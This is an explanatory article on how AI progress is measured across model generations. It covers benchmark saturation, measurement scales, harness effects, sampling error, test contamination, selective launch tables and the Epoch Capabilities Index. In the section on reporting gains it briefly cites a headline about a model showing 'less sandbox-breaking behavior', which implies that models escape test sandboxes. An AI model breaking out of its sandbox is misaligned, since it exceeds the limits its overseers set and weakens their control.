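# Measuring AI progress across model generations, and how people perceive it

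## What a benchmark score can and cannot say about progress

Measuring AI progress means estimating how much more capable AI models become from one generation to the next. A generation is a release, or a numbered family of releases, that a developer presents as the successor to an earlier one. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and their spread to the late 1980s. Developers publish scores when they release a model, independent testers run their own tests, and some groups combine many scores into a single index. Other researchers time how long tasks take people, or study how a team's output changes once it uses AI. People who work with the models every day also form impressions, which often don't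 match the scores.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 started a fairly typical argument about how big an advance the new model was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The results in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, seemed to support him. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. But the same table showed almost no change on the Intelligence Index, in which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis combines about ten benchmarks into one number. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. The firm's first verdict, preserved in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6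 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, was "similar performance". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treated the flat index as contradicting OpenAI's account.

On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index, dropping one science test, GPQA Diamond, and adding two tests of office-type work. A second revision swapped in a harder test of work at a computer's command line, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a test of business workflows. By 9 September Artificial Analysis had Astra at 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47, a lead of six points, up from 0.3 a week earlier. The lead grew because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, their weights and some of the grading. Terminal-Bench 4.0 carries a tenth of the new weight, and Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on it by 19.2 points, so this test accounts for nearly two of the six points.

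Those who called the step big and those who called it small both had real numbers. More numbers would not have settled much, because the two camps disagreed partly about what such numbers can mean.

### How answers become a score

In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the share of tasks a model gets right. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times and averages the results. Astra's 19.2-point lead therefore means it solved about 13 more tasks per run on average.

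Other scoring rules involve more choices. On the workflow test, AutomationBench-AA, a model earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on the whole task if it breaches any guardrail. Astra scores 68.5% under that rule, and the same runs score 41.6% if only fully completed workflows count. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based environments that an agent must explore to work out the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Its scoring also takes account of how many actions the model needs. To set the standard, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

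A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts, retries and limits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a standard harness that lets it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% on one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Both results are genuine, and ARC Prize considered both when it called Astra a "step-function change". But the 99.9% figure alone doesn't show how much the harness contributed.

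### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. This happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from astronomy to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is about 93%. Once the leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, the differences among them could have been noise, and companies stopped reporting the scores.

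A benchmark that is too hard for current models hides progress in the same way. R&D World gives 0.50% as the best early score on ARC-AGI-3, with leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI near zero. Those models surely differed in ability, but their scores could not show it. A few months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous, and the next generation scored close to the maximum.

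A benchmark with a floor and a ceiling tends to produce an S-shaped curve even when the underlying ability grows at a steady pace. Scores barely move, then climb steeply, then flatten. The steep part looks like a breakthrough and the final flat part looks like stagnation, but neither conclusion is reliable without knowing where the models are on the curve.

Testers respond by replacing saturated tests. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because it had saturated; Astra and its predecessor score 96.0% and 94.6% on it in OpenAI's table. Including such a test in an average narrows the gap between strong models. But scores from before and after a replacement are not comparable. VentureBeat reported that top models dropped to 50 or below when the firm rebuilt the index as version 4.0. Someone who compared Astra's 61 on its launch day with its 53 six days later would wrongly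 conclude that the model had got worse. Similarly, Lee writes that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, the test it was meant to succeed, but that nobody can easily say how much harder.

### Which claims need which scale

Race positions form an ordinal scale. They show only the order of finish, so the winner may have been a metre or half a lap ahead of the runner-up.

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, so their ratio is no longer two.

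Sprint times form a ratio scale because they have a true zero. A runner who finishes 100 metres in 20 seconds takes twice as long as one who finishes in 10, and converting the times to minutes does not change that ratio.

Claiming that model A beats model B requires only an ordinal scale. Claiming that one step was bigger than the last compares two differences, so it normally requires an interval scale. Claiming that a model is ten times better requires a ratio scale.

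Benchmarks are confusing because a percentage is itself a ratio scale, so a model at 20% has solved twice as many tasks as a model at 10%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, points out that people seldom care about the score itself, and that trouble starts when they read it as a quantity of ability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, hardly anyone would say that the first is 50% better at maths. With MMLU, even the ratio between scores depends on whether you correct for guessing. GPT-3's score is about 1.4 times GPT-2's, but about 2.6 times if you subtract the 25% that guessing earns from each score.

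The choice of scale can also affect whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. Suppose three successive models score 20, 40 and 55. The gains are 20 and then 15 points, so progress seems to be slowing. But if real ability grows with the square of the score, the three values become 400, 1,600 and 3,025. The gains are then 1,200 and 1,425, so progress is speeding up. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

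Lewis notes that people can still often put gaps in rough order without a unit. Most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, it can be reasonable to claim that one model generation was a much larger step than another, but this claim rests on judgement about what the models can do and can't be established by subtracting one score from another.

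### From the score to what people care about

Any claim of progress based on a benchmark involves two inferences. Suppose a model's score on a programming test rises from 40% to 60%. The first inference is that the model has become better at programming, and the second is that this makes it more useful to people who need software.

How well a score reflects ability depends partly on noise and partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. A mathematics test that mostly rewards knowing the right theorem has weak construct validity as a test of mathematical invention, however carefully the testers grade it. ARC Prize, which is fairly careful on this point, says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and that saturating them is not proof of artificial general intelligence.

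Even an excellent test of an ability can be a poor measure of what people care about. In Lewis's football example, a stopwatch measures running speed almost perfectly, and speed helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer. GPT-6.2 Astra may have shown a similar gap in November 2026. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most of the user feedback was negative. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. His evidence is a collection of reactions rather than a controlled study, but no score on a puzzle test would reveal this kind of gap.

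Benchmark scores can show which of two models is more useful much more easily than they can show how much more useful it is. If score and usefulness both rise whenever ability rises, then a higher score means more usefulness, even if the two relationships are curved. But equal gains in score mean equal gains in usefulness only if the graph of usefulness against score is a straight line, and double the score means double the usefulness only if that line also passes through zero. Hardly anyone has shown that either condition holds for an AI benchmark.

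Even the ranking of models by score is only probably right, because the relationship between scores and ability is noisy and there are several kinds of ability. Astra easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it dropped by about 45 Elo points (a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons) on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis also observed that Astra took far fewer turns on those tasks than its predecessor, 24 against 45. In its summary of first reactions, Latent Space reported that some researchers called the gains large but uneven, which seems about right.

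### Mixed bags of tasks

Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmarks are grab-bags of tasks, scored by the fraction completed. The score has no natural unit because it depends on which tasks the designer included. On a benchmark with 10 easy tasks, 80 of medium difficulty and 10 hard ones, a model that improves in three equal steps, mastering one group at each step, gains 10 points, then 80, then 10. The second gain is larger only because the benchmark has more tasks of medium difficulty.

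Vaintrob's main example is FrontierMath, whose first three tiers hold about 300 problems, so a 20-point jump means about 60 more solved. A new training method may have made the model better at mathematics in general, or those problems may have been similar ones that all required a single skill the model has now learned. The score is the same in both cases, so finding out which happened requires looking at the problems themselves. At that point, Vaintrob says, the benchmark is less a measurement than a collection of useful test cases. It also follows that a score of 50% doesn't mean a model is halfway to automating mathematics.

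Her example also shows that models can be hard to rank. One Gemini 3 model solves roughly 40% of the problems in the lower tiers and 20% in the hardest tier, while another solves roughly 60% and 5%, so it isn't obvious which is better at mathematics.

Vaintrob says she doesn't know how distorted existing benchmarks are, so her argument is more about the risk of distortion than its size. In at least one measured case, the distortion was sizable. When Artificial Analysis changed the contents of its index, a difference of 0.3 points became six.

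She puts more trust in measures that estimate a real quantity directly, such as the length of task a model can complete, how much faster people work with AI than without it, or the profit an agent earns. She also puts more trust in measures whose units come from the activity itself, such as Elo ratings in a game. She gives some credit to task collections whose designers sampled with unusual care, and mentions GDPval, the OpenAI dataset behind the workplace test above, as an attempt at a representative sample of knowledge work. She advises comparing sample outputs side by side to judge how much better a model has become.

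Lewis is less hopeful about the exceptions. He argues that a measure can have good units and still not be proportional to capability, just as halving someone's reaction time doesn't make them twice as clever. He compares AI measures to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so they gave slightly different temperature scales, and physicists had to refine their theory and instruments together over a long period before they had a scale that depended on neither liquid. Those early thermometers gave roughly similar readings, and their makers could check them against the freezing and boiling points of water. AI measures produce curves with different basic shapes, and they have very few such fixed points.

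## How a gain is calculated and reported when a model is released

A release announcement gives readers the old model's score and the new one's, but the size of the gain can be calculated in several ways. Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and its successor answers 95%, while on another benchmark the scores rise from 50% to 55%.

| Description | 90% to 95% | 50% to 55% |
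|---|---|---|
| Points | 5 | 5 |
| Relative gain in correct answers | 5.6% | 10% |
| Reduction in errors | 50% | 10% |
| Odds of success | 9 to 19 | 1 to 1.22 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The error rate is the share of tasks a model fails, so it falls from 10% to 5% when the score rises from 90% to 95%, and from 50% to 45% when the score rises from 50% to 55%. Odds are successes divided by failures, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. Every entry in the table is correct, but the relative size of the two gains depends on the measure. They are equal in percentage points. The gain from 50% is nearly twice as large when measured as a percentage increase in correct answers, and the gain from 90% is five times as large when measured as a percentage reduction in errors.

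### Points, percentages, errors and odds

A gain in percentage points reflects how many more questions a model answers correctly. On a test of 200 questions, a five-point gain means ten more correct answers, whatever the starting score. That is all the information someone needs if they have many similar tasks and value each one equally. But a model that scores 96% can gain at most four more points, however much it improves.

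The relative gain divides the extra correct answers by the old number of correct answers. It suits a business that earns a fixed fee per solved task, since its income would rise by 5.6% or 10%. But the result depends heavily on the starting score. A model that goes from 0.5% to 1% doubles its score with one more correct answer in 200. If it starts at 90%, the most it can gain is about 11%.

For its November 2026 launch of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes this as a 10.2% relative increase. It is also a gain of 8.3 percentage points, a 44% cut in missed vulnerabilities, and a near doubling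 of the odds of finding one, from 4.3 to 8.6. The 44% figure is probably the most useful to a company worried about vulnerabilities it hasn't found. But all four figures describe one test, and Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic puts Mythos 5.2 roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations of this skill.

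The reduction in errors matters most where people have to find and repair each failure. A score of 95% leaves half as much repair work as a score of 90%, and even small reductions can compound over a long chain of steps. The figure is less informative near a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, so a gain of 0.05 percentage points counts as a 100% reduction in errors.

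Faulty questions also distort error rates. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. GPT-4o was marked wrong on 11.3% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 9.8%, a 13% reduction. If no model can earn credit on the faulty questions, avoidable failures fell from 4.8% to 3.3%, a 31% reduction. The gain is 1.5 percentage points either way. The correction is rough because a model sometimes gives the wrong answer that the key lists as correct, either by luck or because it saw the key in training.

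Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike and have a theoretical justification. If a model's log-odds of solving a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty, and all the tasks are equally difficult, then equal steps in ability produce equal steps in log-odds. For example, if a model scores 50% and each successor adds 0.75 to the log-odds, the successors score 68%, 82%, 90% and 95%. The gains in points shrink from 18 to 5, which looks like a slowdown even though ability grows steadily. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the relationship holds only approximately. It also fails at 0% and 100%, where the log-odds are infinite.

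Readers can work out all of these descriptions from both scores and the number of tasks, but they can't work out the others from "half the errors" or "10% better" alone.

### Inside a launch table

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of 14 benchmarks. The new model has the highest percentage on 13, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the other, a test of business workflows.

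Anthropic chose those 14 tests. That isn't sinister, since someone has to choose, but it means the 13 wins did not come from a random sample of tasks. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* makes the same complaint about the graphs OpenAI used to launch GPT-6.2 eight days later. On three of Anthropic's tests (bug rediscovery, protein design and a search test), the table has no figures for any rival, so first place there only means first among Claude models.

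The choice of predecessor makes a bigger difference. The name Fable 5.2 suggests a comparison with Fable 5.1. Between those two models, the score rose from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects. But Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in between, and it scored 45.5% and 21.3%. The gain on FrontierCode is therefore 16.7 points over Fable 5.1 but 3.6 points over Opus 5.5, Anthropic's best earlier model. On the Remote Labor Index, the gain is large over both models, at 23.4 and 20.0 points.

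According to the small print, the scores were not all produced under the same conditions. Most show each model at its highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. On FrontierCode, however, the Fable scores come from the "xhigh" setting and the Gemini score from "medium". On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, each company's scores come from its own set of tasks, so Mythos 5.2's 76.3% and the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber are not results on the same test. The computer-use scores cover only part of the computer-use benchmark, and Anthropic ran the robotics test itself.

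Even the ranking of two models can depend on the scoring rule. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, is scored in two ways. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark the work against a rubric, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 Elo points to 1785 when they compare the models' work head to head.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it put the model 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran Astra at xhigh and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Those nine make up 7% of the test, so including them could have changed Fable's average by a few points.

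OpenAI also reported that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt would average 50% on single attempts, but it would score only about 3% if all five had to be correct and about 97% if one correct answer in five were enough. A "pass rate" with no mention of attempts could mean any of the three.

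Published figures sometimes change after a release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had changed figures in its GPT-6 announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, based on archived snapshots, that five metrics changed. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 5.5% to 11.5%, a figure that came from a reasoning level OpenAI doesn't sell. Astra scored 100% on that test, so the change to Sol's score reduced Astra's reported improvement from about eighteenfold to about ninefold.

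Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, offering a more charitable explanation, told Fortune that figures can change because the model version, harness and grading all keep shifting in the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would take little effort and help whichever explanation is right.

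### How much the harness contributes

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November, and much of the gain came from changes to the harness.

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how few actions a model needs compared with a person, rather than the share of games it wins. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, for each level, scorers divide the person's number of actions by the model's and square the result, with a cap of 1. If a person takes 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets 1% for the level. Cutting the model's actions from 20 to 14 on the same level would raise its score from 25% to 51%. At the benchmark's launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players. This is a tougher standard than the median player, which ARC Prize used in September to compare GPT-6 Astra's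 action counts with people's.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score when ARC-AGI-3 launched, at 0.37%. ARC Prize later announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 4.8 had set a new record of 1.5%. Around that time, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry context forward. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

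In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders found that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much output.

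ARC Prize responded that its standard approach leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Customers use these models with their memory features on, so a test without them understates what customers get. But if every company uses its own harness, the test compares products rather than the models alone. Since September, ARC Prize has run both its standard harness and the one that preserves a model's reasoning, which it calls a "provider adapter".

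| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | no comparable result |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures come from an ARC Prize post that *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes. ARC Prize's own results page lists only the 100.00% score for GPT-6.2, in the same column as 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and without identifying the harness used for each, so it is easy to compare scores that don't match. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did too. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness was about 55 points, which is still enormous.

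GPT-6.2 Astra scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, but only 0.1 higher with the adapter, where the older model's score was already near the maximum. The adapter raises GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30. OpenAI's similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25. Because the increase varies, readers can't subtract a fixed amount from an adapted score to get the standard one.

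The harness also changes how much reasoning effort matters. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none and between 98.0% and 99.9% at every other level. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The adapter also cost less to run, with GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run costing $4,100, compared with $24,200 for its run on the standard harness.

A general memory feature differs from a harness that people build for particular games. In a test with Duke University, a hand-crafted harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. A high score with that kind of harness mostly reflects its builders' understanding of the game.

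### When a gain is within noise

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a test with *n* right-or-wrong questions and a score of *p*, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 200 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points at a score of 90% and 1.5 points at 95%.

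The standard error of a gain is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two scores. For a step from 90% to 95% on a 200-question test, it is 2.6 points. By convention, a difference needs to be about twice its standard error before people treat it as more than chance, so this gain just misses the threshold. A step from 50% to 55% on the same test has a standard error of 5 points and falls well short. The test would need about 800 questions for that gain to reach the threshold.

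This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, comparing their answers one by one is more sensitive. Suppose the new model gets ten more questions right out of 200. If it fixed ten old failures and broke nothing, chance would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 500 times. If it fixed 19 and broke nine, each model's score would be the same as in the first case, but the evidence would be much weaker. This comparison requires results for individual tasks, which ARC Prize publishes for its first two benchmarks but a launch table of percentages doesn't include.

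Anthropic's bug-finding gain of 8.3 points over Opus 5.5 is much larger than sampling error would explain, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points with 1,829 vulnerabilities. On a chart-reading test, Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon by only 0.9 points, 73.4% to 72.5%. Establishing a gap that small at those scores would take nearly 20,000 questions, or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same ones.

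ARC-AGI-3's hidden set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's post on Opus 4.8, and ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, without averaging. With so few games, the standard error of the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could be as high as 9 points, so the 7.6-point gain on the standard harness may be partly or wholly due to chance. The true error is probably smaller because both models played the same games. The 55-point jump from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too big to be due to chance.

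Scores from single runs deserve some suspicion. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. With one run at each setting, we can't tell whether a little reasoning hurts performance on these games or one of the runs was a fluke.

Scores also vary for reasons other than sampling error. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the particular run. Adding more questions won't remove that variation, and choosing the best result biases the score upward. If a company tries six equally good settings, and the random noise in each result has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the six will on average be about 2.5 points too high. A gain of 2 or 3 points between generations could then come entirely from trying more settings for the new model than for the old one.

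### Leaked questions, faulty tests and new versions

If some of a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data, the model can recall the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68%. If its predecessor has the same ability but was trained before the questions leaked, the announcement will report a gain of 8 points. A larger sample doesn't help, because the error raises the score instead of averaging out.

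*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize keeps its main test questions hidden for this reason. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company's servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain the data, admits that some leakage is still possible, and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between scores on its public and hidden questions, though this is an imprecise measure of leakage. ARC Prize considers the public ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the hidden ones, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Exposure to the public games could explain the difference, but so could chance, since there are only 25 public games.

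SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, suffered from leaks and faulty tests. It has 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects, and a model solves a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a selection from the older SWE-bench, after human reviewers had removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the old version and 33.2% on the new one. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%.

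In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark was no longer useful. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a test checks for a detail missing from the task description, a model that works from the description will probably fail, while one that has memorized the original fix can pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization. Separately, maintainers have rejected much of the code that did pass. Anthropic's November table reports FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 instead of this benchmark, so readers can't use it to compare Fable 5.2 with the earlier scores of 33.2% and 80.9%.

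Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, has kept its name for longer. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The gain can be described as 66 points, a ninefold increase in correct answers, a 72% cut in errors, or a roughly 33-fold increase in the odds of success. It is far larger than any plausible sampling error.

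But Fable 5.2 had tools, so its score also reflects what it could look up or calculate with them. If the tools included web search, the model may have found discussions of the questions themselves. The gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, from 65.6% to 74.2%, is a cleaner comparison because Anthropic lists both scores with tools, but it captures less of the change since early 2025.

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued a refined edition of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026, and Anthropic reports 67.7% for the same model on the original exam with tools. These similar scores don't show that the two editions are equally hard, because the questions and the testers differ. To make scores on the two editions comparable, someone would have to run several models on both under the same conditions, preferably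 including a few of the weak models from 2025.

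## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Because benchmarks have floors and ceilings, each one can track progress for only a few years. In maths scores from the research group Epoch AI, Meta's LLaMA-65B got 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in February 2023. GPT-4 got 92% three weeks later, which left too little room for the test to show how far GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 got only 1%, while GPT-5 reached 87% in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, but GPT-4o had scored roughly zero the year before, so that test can't show how far GPT-4 was ahead of LLaMA-65B.

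Averaging several tests doesn't help much, because the average falls whenever someone replaces an easy test with a hard one, as it did for Artificial Analysis. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead gives each model one number for its latent capability, which can't be observed directly, so Epoch infers it from the model's scores on many tests. The method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version behind the index. Google DeepMind funded the work and collaborated on it with Epoch.

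### The formula

Ho and colleagues give every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far C lies above or below D, and that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Since a score can't go below 0% or above 100%, they pass the difference through an S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The result is

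score = σ(α(C − D)).

The remaining symbol, α, is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, a model that can do one can probably do most, so scores rise steeply over a narrow range of capability and α is high. α is low when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores then rise over a wide range of capability.

Equivalently, the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D). A one-unit increase in capability therefore raises the log-odds by α, which has its own value for each benchmark.

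The same gain in capability can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a gain of 20 points, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a gain of 47 points. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see more than twice as much progress as someone who followed only WeirdML.

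If α = 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. Going from 88% to 95% takes about one more unit, so a 7-point gain near the ceiling is about as large on this scale as the 23-point gain from 27% to 50%.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model took only Test 1 and a new model took only Test 2, but a third model took both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and Test 1 has a difficulty of 0.

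| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| Bridge | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 50% | 4 |

The bridge model scored 88% on Test 1, which puts it two units above that test. It scored 12% on Test 2, which puts it two units below that one, so Test 2 has a difficulty of 4. The new model scored 50% on Test 2, so its capability is also 4, five units above the old model. The formula predicts that the new model would get 98% on Test 1 and the old one less than 1% on Test 2, so neither test could have measured the gap between them well on its own.

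This calculation assumes that Test 2 has a slope of 1, which one bridge model isn't enough to establish. If the slope is 2, the same scores put the new model at 3, and the gap shrinks from five units to four. A second bridge model could show which slope is right. If it scored 73% on Test 1, it should score about 5% on Test 2 if the slope is 1, and about 2% if the slope is 2. On a test of 100 questions, those scores differ by three answers, so three answers from one model can change the measured gap between two generations by a fifth.

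### The joint fit, the zero and the unit

With real data, nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the capabilities. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or how much computation went into training, so the fairly steady rise in capabilities over time isn't built into the method.

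One capability for each model, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, makes 255 unknowns, but the scores can determine only 253 of them. If you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, each difference C − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The predictions also stay the same if you halve all the capabilities and difficulties and double all the slopes. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, and someone has to choose them.

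In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old language-understanding test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. Neither version has a true zero, so each is at best an interval scale, and percentage differences between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the paper's scale, for example, but 15% higher on the public index.

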